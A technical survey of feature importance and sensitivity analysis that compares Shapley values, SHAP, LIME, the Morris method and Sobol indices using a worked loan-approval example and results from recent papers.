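Each pass takes n + 1 runs of the model. With a single fixed baseline, the credits in every pass add up to the full change in output, so the estimates satisfy completeness even after one pass. The individual scores need more passes to estimate precisely. In the loan example with the zero baseline, income's credit is 1 in two-thirds of orders and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is about 0.47. The standard error is about 0.05 after 100 passes, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 passes.

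KernelSHAP samples sets of features instead of orderings of features and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Sarpong and Commey note that with suitable weights the results match the exact Shapley values in expectation. For ensembles of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using records of how the training cases passed through the trees.

Even with sampling, explaining a large model's predictions can take a lot of computation. Rawal and colleagues report that, by default, SHAP makes 500 extra calls to a model for each prediction it explains, and LIME makes 5,000. When they explained a language model's predictions about Indian court appeals without a graphics processor, each SHAP explanation took 1,320 seconds on average.

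### Correlated features

When features are correlated, absent features can take their values in two ways. Marginal removal draws them from the population without regard to the features that remain:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the remaining features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here x_S stands for the applicant's values for the features in S, and X_rest for random values of the others. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two kinds of removal give the same result only when the features are independent, as they are in the population used so far.

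Suppose instead that half of the applicants have both an income and savings, and the other half have neither. Guarantors remain independent of both. In this population, a simpler model that approves anyone with an income makes exactly the same decisions as the original one. The Shapley values for the applicant at (1,1,1) are:

| Model | Removal | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
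| Income AND (savings OR guarantor) | Marginal | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| Income only | Marginal | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Income AND (savings OR guarantor) | Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Income only | Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Marginal removal keeps the applicant's income but often sets her savings to zero, a combination that nobody in this population has. The two models therefore get different scores, although they treat every real applicant identically. A model learned from data can behave arbitrarily on impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate illegally against real people but not on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

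Conditional removal avoids creating impossible applicants, but it gives savings a score of 1/4 even in a model that doesn't use savings, because savings reveal whether someone has an income. Some researchers want this property because it can expose a lender that doesn't use race directly but uses neighbourhood as a proxy for it. Others, including Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, consider it paradoxical to give any credit to a feature that has no effect on the function.

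Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal, arguing that it is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use it to measure what information the features carry about the decisions, but not to describe the function itself. A bank that wants to know which inputs its code relies on needs marginal removal.

Conditional removal is also harder to compute. With d features, it requires estimating up to 2ᵈ conditional distributions with additional models. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP draws absent features from their marginal distribution, so a "SHAP value" may be either conditional or marginal.

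Accuracy-based measures have a similar problem. In the correlated population, shuffling savings creates applicants who have an income without savings, and savings scores 1/8 for the original model. Retraining without just one of the two features doesn't reduce accuracy, because the other carries the same information. LOCO therefore gives both features 0, even though a model without both could do no better than guess.

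### Can an importance ranking survive retraining?

The correlated population causes another difficulty, because training might produce either of two models that fit the data perfectly. One approves anyone with an income, and the other approves anyone with savings. Marginal removal assigns all the credit to income in the first model and to savings in the second.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. They define three properties of a ranking:

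- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the feature a higher importance score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. This is a different property from the completeness of scores that add up.

The theorem holds that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated with each other). The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other. If it is also stable, it keeps the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

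The work is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers and presumably not yet peer-reviewed. The proof is short and its logic is sound, and the researchers checked it with the proof assistant Lean. But such a check cannot establish that the Rashomon property holds for a real training procedure. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does when the features are interchangeable in the data and training is random and treats them symmetrically. They acknowledge that one step, which rules out exact ties between the features' scores, is informal. Highly correlated features are also not always interchangeable. If one is a cleaner measurement than the other, training may favour it every time, and the theorem then does not apply.

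Their numerical predictions are less well supported than the theorem. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, they predict that the dominant feature in a correlated pair scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as the other, where ρ is the correlation. This ratio is 5.26 at ρ = 0.9. In their own simulations, which counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratio was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

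The solution is to give up completeness and allow ties or, more generally, a partial order that leaves some pairs unranked. DASH trains many models with different random seeds and averages the magnitude of each feature's SHAP values across them. It then divides the average difference in importance between two features by its standard error, and treats the pair as unstable if the ratio is below 1.96. Ranking a pair reliably takes an estimated 2.71·σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is how much that difference varies between models. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. If Δ is 0, no number of models is enough, and the pair should be reported as a tie.

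An averaged ranking describes what a training procedure tends to learn. A customer who asks why the lender refused her needs scores for the model that made the decision, and a faithful, complete ranking can still exist for that one model. The theorem matters to her if the lender retrains the model every month, because the lender's stated reasons could change while its decisions stay the same.

### Objections to Shapley values

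Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are not a suitable general measure of importance, even when computed exactly. Several of their objections concern the conditions that make the Shapley value unique.

A feature's score depends on how many columns describe the same fact. Suppose a lender requires both an income and a guarantor, and half of the applicants have each, independently. An applicant with both gets a score of 3/8 for each. If the records contain the guarantor twice and an analyst counts both columns as features, conditional removal gives income 5/12 and each guarantor column 1/6. Income's score has risen and the guarantor's total has fallen to 1/3, although the lender's decisions are the same. Two fairness audits of the same model could disagree because one of them included a redundant column.

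Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses causal knowledge. If one feature is known to cause another, their method averages only over orders in which the cause comes first. The duplicate column then scores 0. If all the permitted orders count equally, the other scores need not return to what they were without the duplicate, although Kumar and colleagues say they do. In the example, income would still get 5/12 and the original guarantor column 1/3. Kumar and colleagues also object that the results depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst has.

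Critics also target additivity, which is less intuitively appealing than the other conditions. Without it, a rule could give 0 to features that never contribute and divide the total equally among the rest. The loan applicant's three features would then get 1/3 each, which hides the special role of income. Additivity excludes this rule and also justifies averaging scores over a population of baselines. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity suits additive models but argue that it is much less useful for models whose features interact.

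If a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average 0, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For an input of 100 and 0.5, the output is 50 and each feature scores 25. This looks wrong to someone who wants to know which input to change, since adding 1 to the smaller number raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by only 0.5. The equal scores are defensible as a measure of contribution, because replacing either number with its average of 0 reduces the output to 0.

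The distinction between importance and sensitivity also answers the objection that a score gives bad advice about what to change. Kumar and colleagues consider f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so a person at x = 1, whose output is 2, gets a score of 2. She might conclude that a higher x would help, but she is already at the maximum and any change would lower the output. The score correctly measures how far her value of x raises her output above the average. It doesn't measure sensitivity, though Kumar and colleagues are right that people may read it that way.

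Their objection about human explanation is harder to dismiss. People usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, but the average output may be an outcome that nobody can receive, such as three-eighths of a loan. Merrick and Taly instead compare the input with actual reference cases, as in the table of baselines above, although someone still has to choose those cases.

People also prefer some causes to others. Kumar and colleagues take an example from the literature on explanation, in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people would rather cite the temperature, which is necessary, than either mutation, which is not. The example has the same structure as the loan model, with temperature in place of income, so with a zero baseline the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature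 and 1/6 for each mutation. Removing one feature at a time would give scores of 1, 0 and 0, which match people's preference exactly but don't show that the beetle needs at least one of the mutations. The Shapley values give the mutations some credit, but they divide it in a way that few people would.

Shapley's conditions concern v, so a method can satisfy them while behaving strangely with respect to the model f. In the correlated population, for example, savings contributes to v under conditional removal, so a positive score satisfies the dummy condition even for the model that ignores savings. Gevaert and Saeys respond to this criticism by stating guarantees about f itself and working out which methods meet them. This makes it easier to choose a method, but the user still has to decide which guarantees matter.

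### Importance as a search for the best subset

Some researchers rank features by asking which small group would be the most useful for prediction. Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, define the task as finding

m* = argmax_m Σₓ Q(x, m),

where m is a list of zeros and ones that keeps exactly s features, and Q is how well a learning system performs on case x with only those features. The features in the best subset then receive scores, and the others are left out of the ranking.

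In the original loan population, a predictor using income alone can match 7/8 of the lender's decisions. Adding only savings or only a guarantor doesn't improve this, but adding both lets the predictor match every decision. A search that adds one feature at a time and stops when accuracy no longer improves would therefore keep only income. Checking every subset avoids this mistake but quickly becomes infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000.

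Wojtas and Chen used two neural networks to guide the search. An operator network learns the prediction task with different subsets of features, and a selector network learns to predict the operator's error for each subset. The procedure starts with every feature half included. It picks the s most promising features using the selector's gradient, which is the rate at which the predicted error changes as a feature's inclusion changes. It then tries swapping features in and out, adds some random subsets to avoid settling on a poor choice, and trains the operator on the new candidates. After training, the procedure ranks the features by the selector's gradients at the best subset.

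In the paper's tests on synthetic, benchmark and real data, the approach outperformed several earlier ranking and selection methods, but it is not guaranteed to find the best subset. Because it explains a network trained for the purpose, its ranking describes which features are useful for the task, not necessarily those an existing model uses.

### Importance as predictiveness

Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues proposed in August 2026, scores each feature by how well its value predicts an existing model's output, without running the model on any altered inputs. For a model C, it learns one function f_j for each feature such that

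C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ_{j∈J} f_j(x_j))

for every set J of known features. G is the best guess when nothing is known. F leaves the sum unchanged for numerical outputs and converts it to a probability for classifications. The score of feature j is f_j(x_j).

Rule of Thumb fits these functions to recorded inputs and outputs. During training, it keeps each feature with probability p, hides the rest, and adjusts the functions to reduce the error of the resulting predictions. This makes the scores useful when only some features are known, and a single fit covers the whole dataset.

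For the loan model with independent features, squared error and no conversion to probabilities, G is 3/8. Learning that an applicant has an income raises the expected output from 3/8 to 3/4, so income scores 3/8. Learning that she has savings raises it to only 1/2, so savings scores 1/8, and so does the guarantor. These happen to equal the permutation scores, but they are specific to her values. An applicant without an income would score −3/8 for income.

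Rule of Thumb and SHAP can differ on whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. Rawal and colleagues explained a diabetes model's prediction for a 30-year-old with both methods. Age lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb and raised it according to SHAP.

Its main practical advantage is speed. On the court appeals, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds, including training, and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Its scores agreed with human annotations of the important passages slightly better than SHAP's did, at 0.77 against 0.74 on a scale where chance is about 0.5. Rawal and colleagues caution that this measures agreement with law students, not the quality of an explanation.

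Rule of Thumb was also tested against Slack's attack, which hides a model's use of a sensitive feature such as race. In each of ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of explanations, while SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5%, with one exception. The attack works by changing the model's behaviour on artificial inputs, which Rule of Thumb never uses.

When features are correlated, a method that avoids artificial inputs can assign importance to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the lender's model reads only income, in the population where income and savings always occur together. With p = 1/2, Rule of Thumb gives income and savings 1/3 each, because each predicts the decision equally well. Rule of Thumb can even score variables that the model never receives. Rawal and colleagues used it to test whether race, gender or political orientation predicted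 a language model's choices among job applicants, and found their importance negligible. A high score would have shown that the choices differed between groups, but not that the model had used group membership to make them.

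## How is sensitivity to a feature defined and computed?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, trace it to the statistical design of experiments. It developed in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers had enough computing power to experiment on simulations as well as physical systems. Hydrologists, nuclear engineers and economists now use it, and the European Union requires it when officials assess policies.

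A typical subject of sensitivity analysis is HBV, a model that simulates how rain and snow turn into river flow. Yeste, Melsen and colleagues (2026), in *Technical note*, analysed a version with 13 uncertain parameters, including the temperature threshold for snow and the most water that the soil can hold. A hydrologist may want to know which parameters matter most, so that she can concentrate on measuring them better. This is called factor prioritisation. She may also want to know which parameters hardly matter, so that she can set them to any plausible value and simplify the model. This is called factor fixing, and it needs a different measure because a parameter that has little effect by itself can still matter in combination with another.

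In sensitivity analysis of a trained model, the features take the place of the uncertain parameters. Local sensitivity analysis examines small changes around one input, while global sensitivity analysis varies all the features together over a whole population.

### The slope at one input

The simplest local measure is the partial derivative, ∂f/∂x_j. This is the rate at which the output changes as feature j changes and the other features stay fixed. For the loan formula f = i · (s + g − s·g), the derivatives are

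∂f/∂i = s + g − s·g, ∂f/∂s = i · (1 − g), ∂f/∂g = i · (1 − s).

At (1,1,1) the derivatives equal 1, 0 and 0, the same as the earlier scores from removing one feature at a time. For an applicant with only an income, they are 0, 1 and 1. Losing the income would change nothing, because the lender already refuses her, but gaining either savings or a guarantor would get her the loan.

For a neural network, software finds the derivatives by backpropagation, which works back from the output to the inputs, multiplying the slopes of successive steps. Suppose a small network makes the loan decision by computing z = 2i + s + g − 2.5 and converting z to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It approves anyone whose p is above 0.5, which gives the same eight decisions as the loan formula. At (1,1,1), z is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), or about 0.15. Multiplying this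 by the slope of z with respect to each feature, which is 2 for income and 1 for each of the others, gives derivatives of about 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15.

Neural network software already includes backpropagation, because training uses it to adjust the weights. One backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every feature and takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once. This makes the method practical for images, where each pixel is a feature. A saliency map, which Karen Simonyan and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, shows each pixel's derivative as brightness, usually without its sign.

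The loan formula and the network make identical decisions about real applicants, but at (1,1,1) the formula's derivatives are in the ratio 1:0:0 and the network's are in the ratio 2:1:1. They differ because a derivative depends on what the function does between the inputs that occur, such as for an applicant with 0.99 of an income. A third version could approve whenever 2i + s + g is at least 3, with no probabilities. The applicant's total is 4, so a tiny change in any feature has no effect and all three derivatives are 0. Decision trees have the same problem because their output changes only at the thresholds.

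Finite differences avoid this problem by using a step of a chosen size h:

[f(x₁, …, x_j + h, …, x_d) − f(x)] / h.

Forward finite differences need no access to the model's internals and take d + 1 model runs for d features. If the step size h is too small, rounding errors can dominate the result, and a decision tree's output may not change at all. If h is too large, the result no longer describes the model's behavior near the input x. For a feature that can only be 0 or 1, the sensible step is to switch it to the other value.

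### Units and distance

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) point out in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* that derivatives can't rank features measured in different units. In the earlier investment model, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, the second investment has the larger derivative when both amounts are in dollars. Recording the first in thousands of dollars raises its derivative to 1,050 and reverses the ranking, although the investments haven't changed.

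Some researchers divide each derivative by the sum of all the derivatives' magnitudes. This doesn't help when the units differ, because the sum mixes them too. The differential importance measure first multiplies each derivative by a change in its feature:

D_j = (∂f/∂x_j · Δx_j) / Σₖ (∂f/∂x_k · Δx_k).

The units cancel, but someone has to choose how much to change each input. For the investor with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, adding a dollar to each attributes 90% of the total to the second investment, while increasing each by 1% attributes 91% to the first. Both figures are correct for the change used to compute them.

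A derivative describes a function only very close to a given input. The function 2 − (x − 1)² has a slope of 0 at x = 1, but moving x to 3 lowers the output from 2 to −2.

### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME estimates slopes over a wider area. The linear model that it fits to variations of an input minimises

Σₖ wₖ · [f(zₖ) − b₀ − Σ_j b_j·z_kj]²,

where zₖ is the k-th variation, z_kj is the value of its feature j, and the weight wₖ is larger for variations closer to the original input. The coefficients b_j are the scores.

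In the loan example, all eight kinds of applicant can serve as variations of (1,1,1). The scores then depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance:

| Weight of each variation | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all eight | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Halved for each feature that differs | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Divided by ten for each feature that differs | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

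As the neighbourhood shrinks, LIME's scores approach 1, 0 and 0, the values obtained by flipping one feature at a time. If all points are weighted equally, the scores describe each feature's average effect over the whole population. How local the scores are therefore depends on how strongly the weights favour nearby points.

For numerical features in a table, LIME's standard software by default divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. It then replaces the feature with a yes-or-no variable that records whether a variation falls in the same bin as the original input. The coefficient therefore measures how the output differs between inputs inside the applicant's bin and inputs outside it, instead of a slope.

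Binning can reverse the sign of LIME's score. Suppose a credit score equals income in thousands of dollars, incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an applicant earns 30. The slope is 1, so a higher income would raise her score. But the average score is 37.5 in her bin, which runs from 25 to 50, and about 54.2 outside it, so LIME gives her income a score of −16.7, the difference between the two. That is a reasonable measure of whether her income helped or hurt her compared with other people's, which makes it closer to importance than to sensitivity. It would be wrong as advice on whether to raise or lower her income. Users who want slopes can turn the binning off.

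### Many local steps: the Morris method

Changing one feature at a time around a single point can miss most of a model's behaviour, as it does for the loan model at (0,0,0). The part it misses grows quickly with the number of features. With three features, the points it can reach from the centre of a cube enclose only a sixth of the cube's volume, and with five features the share is below 1%.

Max Morris proposed a remedy in 1991 that takes such steps from many starting points:

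1. Scale each feature to run from 0 to 1, divide the range into a few levels, and choose a random starting point on this grid.
2. Change one feature by a fixed step Δ, run the model, and divide the change in output by Δ. The result is the feature's elementary effect at that point.
3. Leave that feature at its new value and change another. Continue until every feature has changed once.
4. Repeat the procedure from r random starting points, often between 5 and 15.

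van Stein, Raponi and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI*, summarise the results for each feature with two numbers. The first, μ*, is the average magnitude of its elementary effects and measures its overall influence. The second, σ, is their standard deviation. Morris originally averaged the effects with their signs, but positive and negative effects could then cancel out, so later researchers switched to magnitudes.

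One path through the loan model might start at (0,0,0) and change savings, then income, then the guarantor. The output stays at 0, rises to 1, then stays at 1, so the elementary effects are 0 for savings, 1 for income and 0 for the guarantor. Over many paths, μ* is 3/4 for income and 1/4 for each of the others. The paths resemble the random orders used to estimate Shapley values, but they can start at any point and have no fixed endpoint.

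The standard deviation, σ, is about 0.43 for all three features. A large σ means that a feature's effect varies across the input space, either because the output is nonlinear in that feature or because the feature interacts with others. The Morris method generally can't distinguish these two causes. In the loan model, each feature has only two values, which rules out nonlinearity in a single feature, so the variation must come from interactions, though σ doesn't show which features interact.

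Derivative-based global sensitivity measures replace the fixed steps with derivatives at random points and average their magnitudes or their squares. Borgonovo and colleagues show that neural-network researchers had been using the same quantities since the 1990s under other names. These averages take little computation, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) explains that under certain conditions they set an upper limit on the total Sobol index described below. A feature whose average squared derivative is close to zero can therefore safely be held constant.

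### Splitting the variance

Ilya Sobol' wanted to know how much of the uncertainty in a model's output each uncertain input feature causes, according to the tribute *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)* (Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad, 2026). His method divides the output's variance among the features and their combinations.

The loan model shows how this works. Let I, S and G equal +1 if the applicant has an income, savings or a guarantor, and −1 if not. The model is then exactly

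f = 3/8 + (3/8)I + (1/8)S + (1/8)G + (1/8)IS + (1/8)IG − (1/8)SG − (1/8)ISG.

The constant 3/8 is the approval rate. The next three terms are the main effects, the average effect of each feature on its own. The remaining terms are interactions, which are what is left after subtracting the terms that involve fewer features. For the applicant at (1,1,1), the terms add up to 1.

Any function of independent features has a decomposition of this kind:

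f(x) = f₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_{j<k} f_jk(x_j, x_k) + … + f_{1…d}(x).

Here f₀ is the average output. The term for a set of features u is the average output when those features are known, minus every term for a smaller set:

f_u(x_u) = E[f(X) | X_u = x_u] − Σ_{v⊂u} f_v(x_v).

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, turn this into a division of the variance in four steps:

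1. Square both sides.
2. Subtract f₀² from both sides.
3. Average over all inputs. The product of any two different terms averages to zero when the features are independent, so only the squares remain.
4. Since every term except f₀ has an average of zero, each averaged square is that term's variance.

The result is

Var(f) = Σ_j Var(f_j) + Σ_{j<k} Var(f_jk) + … + Var(f_{1…d}).

In the loan model, the square of each product of +1s and −1s is 1, so a term's variance is its squared coefficient. Income contributes 9/64, savings 1/64, the guarantor 1/64, and each of the four interactions 1/64. These add up to 15/64, which matches the variance of an output that is 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. The interactions account for 4/15 of the variance.

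### First-order and total indices

A feature's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that comes from its main effect:

S_j = Var(E[f(X) | X_j]) / Var(f).

This is the average share of the uncertainty that would disappear if someone learned the value of feature j, which makes it suitable for factor prioritisation. Its total index adds every interaction that involves the feature. Equivalently, it is the average share of the variance that would remain if someone knew all the other features:

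T_j = E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)] / Var(f).

| | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.73 |
| Total index | 0.80 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1.33 |

The first-order indices add up to less than 1 because they leave out interactions, while the total indices add up to more than 1 because they count each interaction once for every feature in it.

Factor fixing requires the total index. Savings explain less than 7% of the variance by themselves, so an analyst who looked only at first-order indices might treat everyone as having no savings. This would change the decision for applicants with an income, savings and no guarantor, who make up one-eighth of the population. In an extreme case, a lender approves applicants who have exactly one of two features. If each feature is independently present in half of the applicants, knowing either one leaves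 the chance of approval at 1/2, so both first-order indices are 0, even though both total indices are 1.

The total index is also closely related to permutation importance. Yeste and colleagues describe a result by Pengfei Wei and colleagues: if the features are independent, the total index equals the average squared change in output after shuffling a feature, divided by twice the output's variance. In this setting, the two fields had developed the same measure. Shuffling income changes 3/8 of the loan decisions, so its total index is 3/8 divided by 2 × 15/64, or 0.80. Shuffling savings changes 1/8 of them, which gives 0.267.

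### Sharing out the interactions

Neither index divides the variance completely without counting any part of it twice. Shapley effects do, by applying Shapley's formula to the variance. The statistician Art Owen proposed the approach in 2014. The value of a set of features is the variance that knowing them would explain:

v(u) = Var(E[f(X) | X_u]).

When the features are independent, the formula splits each interaction equally among the features involved. Income gets all of its main effect, half of each of its two-way interactions and a third of the three-way interaction. In units of 1/64, that is 9 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 31/3 out of a total of 15, a share of 31/45, or about 0.69. Savings and the guarantor each get 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 7/3, a share of 7/45, or about 0.16.

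Owen proved that with independent features, a Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices. This makes it a convenient single summary but less useful for either of the original aims, because a share of 0.16 for savings is neither the variance that would disappear if savings became known nor the variance that would remain if savings were the only unknown. Unlike the Shapley values for a single prediction, Shapley effects also have no sign, so they don't show whether savings help or hurt.

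Variance is only one way to summarise how much an output varies. The delta index compares the output's whole distribution before and after someone learns a feature's value, and averages the difference over the feature's possible values. For the loan model, learning about income moves the probability of approval from 3/8 to either 3/4 or 0, a shift of 3/8 both times, so income's delta index is 3/8. For savings and the guarantor, it is 1/8 each. When outputs can take many values, the delta index can reflect effects that don't change the average output, such as making extreme outputs more common.

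### The population and its correlations

All of these global measures depend on the distribution of the inputs. If 90% of applicants had a guarantor instead of half, the total index of savings would fall from 0.267 to about 0.05 under the same lending rule, because few people would need savings to get a loan. In engineering, analysts often set a range for each parameter and treat every value in it as equally likely. For a learned model, the natural choice is the distribution of the cases it will be used on, but this requires knowing that distribution.

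Correlated features cause a deeper problem, because the decomposition is no longer unique and the products of its different terms no longer average to zero. In the earlier population where income and savings always occur together, either feature reveals the decision exactly. The formulas above then give each feature a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 0. Someone prioritising features would put both at the top, while someone fixing features would conclude that both are dispensable, even though together they determine the decision and each is dispensable only if the other is known.

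Shapley effects still sum to 1 in this population, with 1/2 each for income and savings and 0 for the guarantor. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley effects for correlated inputs because they add up correctly. But Shapley effects use conditional averages, so savings would get 1/2 even in a model that ignores savings, as with conditional removal.

Methods that change features independently can produce unrealistic inputs, as marginal removal does. This matters less for simulations, which usually give meaningful results throughout the ranges that engineers set. For learned models, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing derivatives or elementary effects only where training data are plentiful. This keeps the analysis realistic but can leave out the unusual inputs on which a model is most likely to fail.

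### The cost in model runs

A standard way to estimate Sobol indices starts with two tables, A and B, each containing n random inputs. For each feature, the analyst makes a copy of A and replaces that feature's column with the one from B. With d features, running the model on all d + 2 tables gives estimates of every first-order and total index. A feature's total index is computed from the average squared difference between the outputs for A and for that feature's copy.

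| Method | Model runs for d features | Example with 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation at one input | One forward and one backward pass | The same |
| Finite differences at one input | d + 1 | 11 |
| LIME at one input, default setting | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Morris method with r paths | r(d + 1) | 110 if r = 10 |
| First-order and total Sobol indices | n(d + 2) | 120,000 if n = 10,000 |

Yeste and colleagues used n = 10,000, so their analysis of HBV's 13 parameters took 150,000 runs for each river. That many runs is feasible for a fast simulation but not for one that takes hours per run. Scholbeck and colleagues describe a common compromise, which is to use the Morris method or average derivatives to screen out unimportant inputs, then compute Sobol indices only for the rest.

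Another solution is to fit a surrogate to a modest number of runs and analyse the surrogate. Francom and Nachtsheim tested this on a ten-parameter simulation of material strength. A surrogate based on 1,000 runs gave about the same first-order and total indices as two million runs of FAST, a method that varies each input at its own frequency and detects those frequencies in the output. FAST was unreliable with 1,000 runs and became more accurate than the surrogate only after tens of thousands. One parameter alone explained about 70% of the variance, and its interaction with another explained a further 6%. These results come from one simulation, and a surrogate would need more runs to approximate a more irregular one.

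van Stein and colleagues compared methods on 24 benchmark functions with 2 to 64 inputs, using between 128 and 32,768 samples. The Morris method gave the most stable results overall. They caution that stability is not accuracy, since a method that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable. In a second test, on random linear functions with up to 8,192 inputs, the Morris method and linear regression ranked the inputs best when samples were scarce, while Sobol indices needed many more. Linear functions have no interactions, however, so this test could not penalise the Morris method for its main weakness. The researchers went on to apply the method to a genomic prediction model with 27,205 genetic markers, partly because it can change markers in groups instead of one by one.

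### Results on learned models

Learned models usually take little compute to run, but they can have far more inputs than a simulation. With n = 10,000, a network with 10,000 inputs would need about 100 million runs for a full set of Sobol indices. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these runs by reusing existing inputs and outputs. Given-data methods sort the cases into bins by one feature's value and measure how much the average output differs between bins, which estimates the first-order index. The same cases work for every feature. Portone and colleagues process them in batches to save memory, which makes the method practical for networks with more than 10,000 inputs. They also found that the usual choice of bins, with an equal number of cases in each, can bias the results considerably even in large samples.

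*Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) instead approximates the model with a surrogate called a polynomial chaos expansion. This is a sum of polynomials in which the product of any two different ones averages to zero, so the Sobol indices can be computed from the squared coefficients, as they were for the loan model written with +1s and −1s.

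Several recent comparisons have found that different methods produce similar rankings. In the study of river models, Yeste and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network to imitate HBV and two simpler simulations. Permutation importance on these surrogates reproduced the order and relative size of the original simulations' total Sobol indices. Average SHAP magnitudes preserved the order. A linear surrogate explained only 26% of the variation in HBV's output, compared with 74% and 79% for the two simpler simulations.

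The researchers deliberately let the surrogates overfit and didn't test them on separate data. This would normally be a concern, because shuffling a parameter creates inputs that the surrogate has never seen. But they could compare the results with indices from the simulations themselves, which is a stronger check than a test set. The parameters were independent by design, so the agreement may not carry over to ordinary datasets with correlated features.

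*A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) used the Morris method and Sobol indices to measure how structural properties of the data, such as information density, affect the performance of two models that find names of people, places and organisations in text. The two methods gave highly consistent results. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applied the Morris method to a simulation of human physiology and SHAP to a tree-based surrogate, and the two methods largely agreed on the three most important inputs. The paper treats SHAP only as a secondary check, because the Morris method measures how the simulation responds to deliberate changes, while SHAP describes how the surrogate associates inputs with outputs in the observed data.

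Agreement on the top few inputs is weak evidence that the methods measure the same thing, since an input that dominates a model will rank first on almost any measure. The methods differ when interactions are strong. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) examines partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature. The variance of this curve is the feature's main effect, so the plot can be flat for a feature that matters a great deal through interactions. For the lender that approves applicants with exactly one of two features, the plot is flat at 1/2 for both.

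Palar and colleagues instead draw a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve, and average the curves' standard deviations. For that lender, every curve goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the average is 1/2 and the feature's effect is visible. They tested the measure on a mathematical function, a wind turbine and an aircraft wing section, and found that it can rank inputs differently from the total Sobol index. It requires more computation, about d·N·K runs for N cases and K values along each curve, but the curves show how the output responds as well as how much.

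X-VARS examines differences in output between pairs of inputs at various distances from each other. Razavi and colleagues, who developed the method, claim that it is much more efficient than SHAP and gives more information about interactions, but their conference abstract includes no measurements to support this.

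## Why treat importance and sensitivity as two problems, and when do they disagree?

Researchers often use sensitivity to measure importance. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018), for example, selects a neural network's most important features by their gradients, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For each feature and each output, it takes the root mean square of the derivative over all cases, then scores the feature by its highest value for any output. *SmoothGrad* (2017) also presents a map of pixel derivatives, which it calls a "sensitivity map", as a way to find important pixels. It reduces the noise in these maps by averaging the gradients over many slightly altered copies of an image.

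Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) dispute the assumption behind this practice in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* They accept that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but report experiments in which gradients didn't necessarily find the features that deserve credit for a prediction. Three simple functions show how this can happen.

### Scale, saturation and baselines

Suppose f = 10a + b, where a and b are independent and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The derivatives are 10 and 1, so the output is more sensitive to a. But a contributes only 10² × 0.1² = 1 to the variance of the output, while b contributes 1² × 3² = 9. If we chose one feature by root-mean-square gradient, we would pick a, which accounts for only 10% of the variance.

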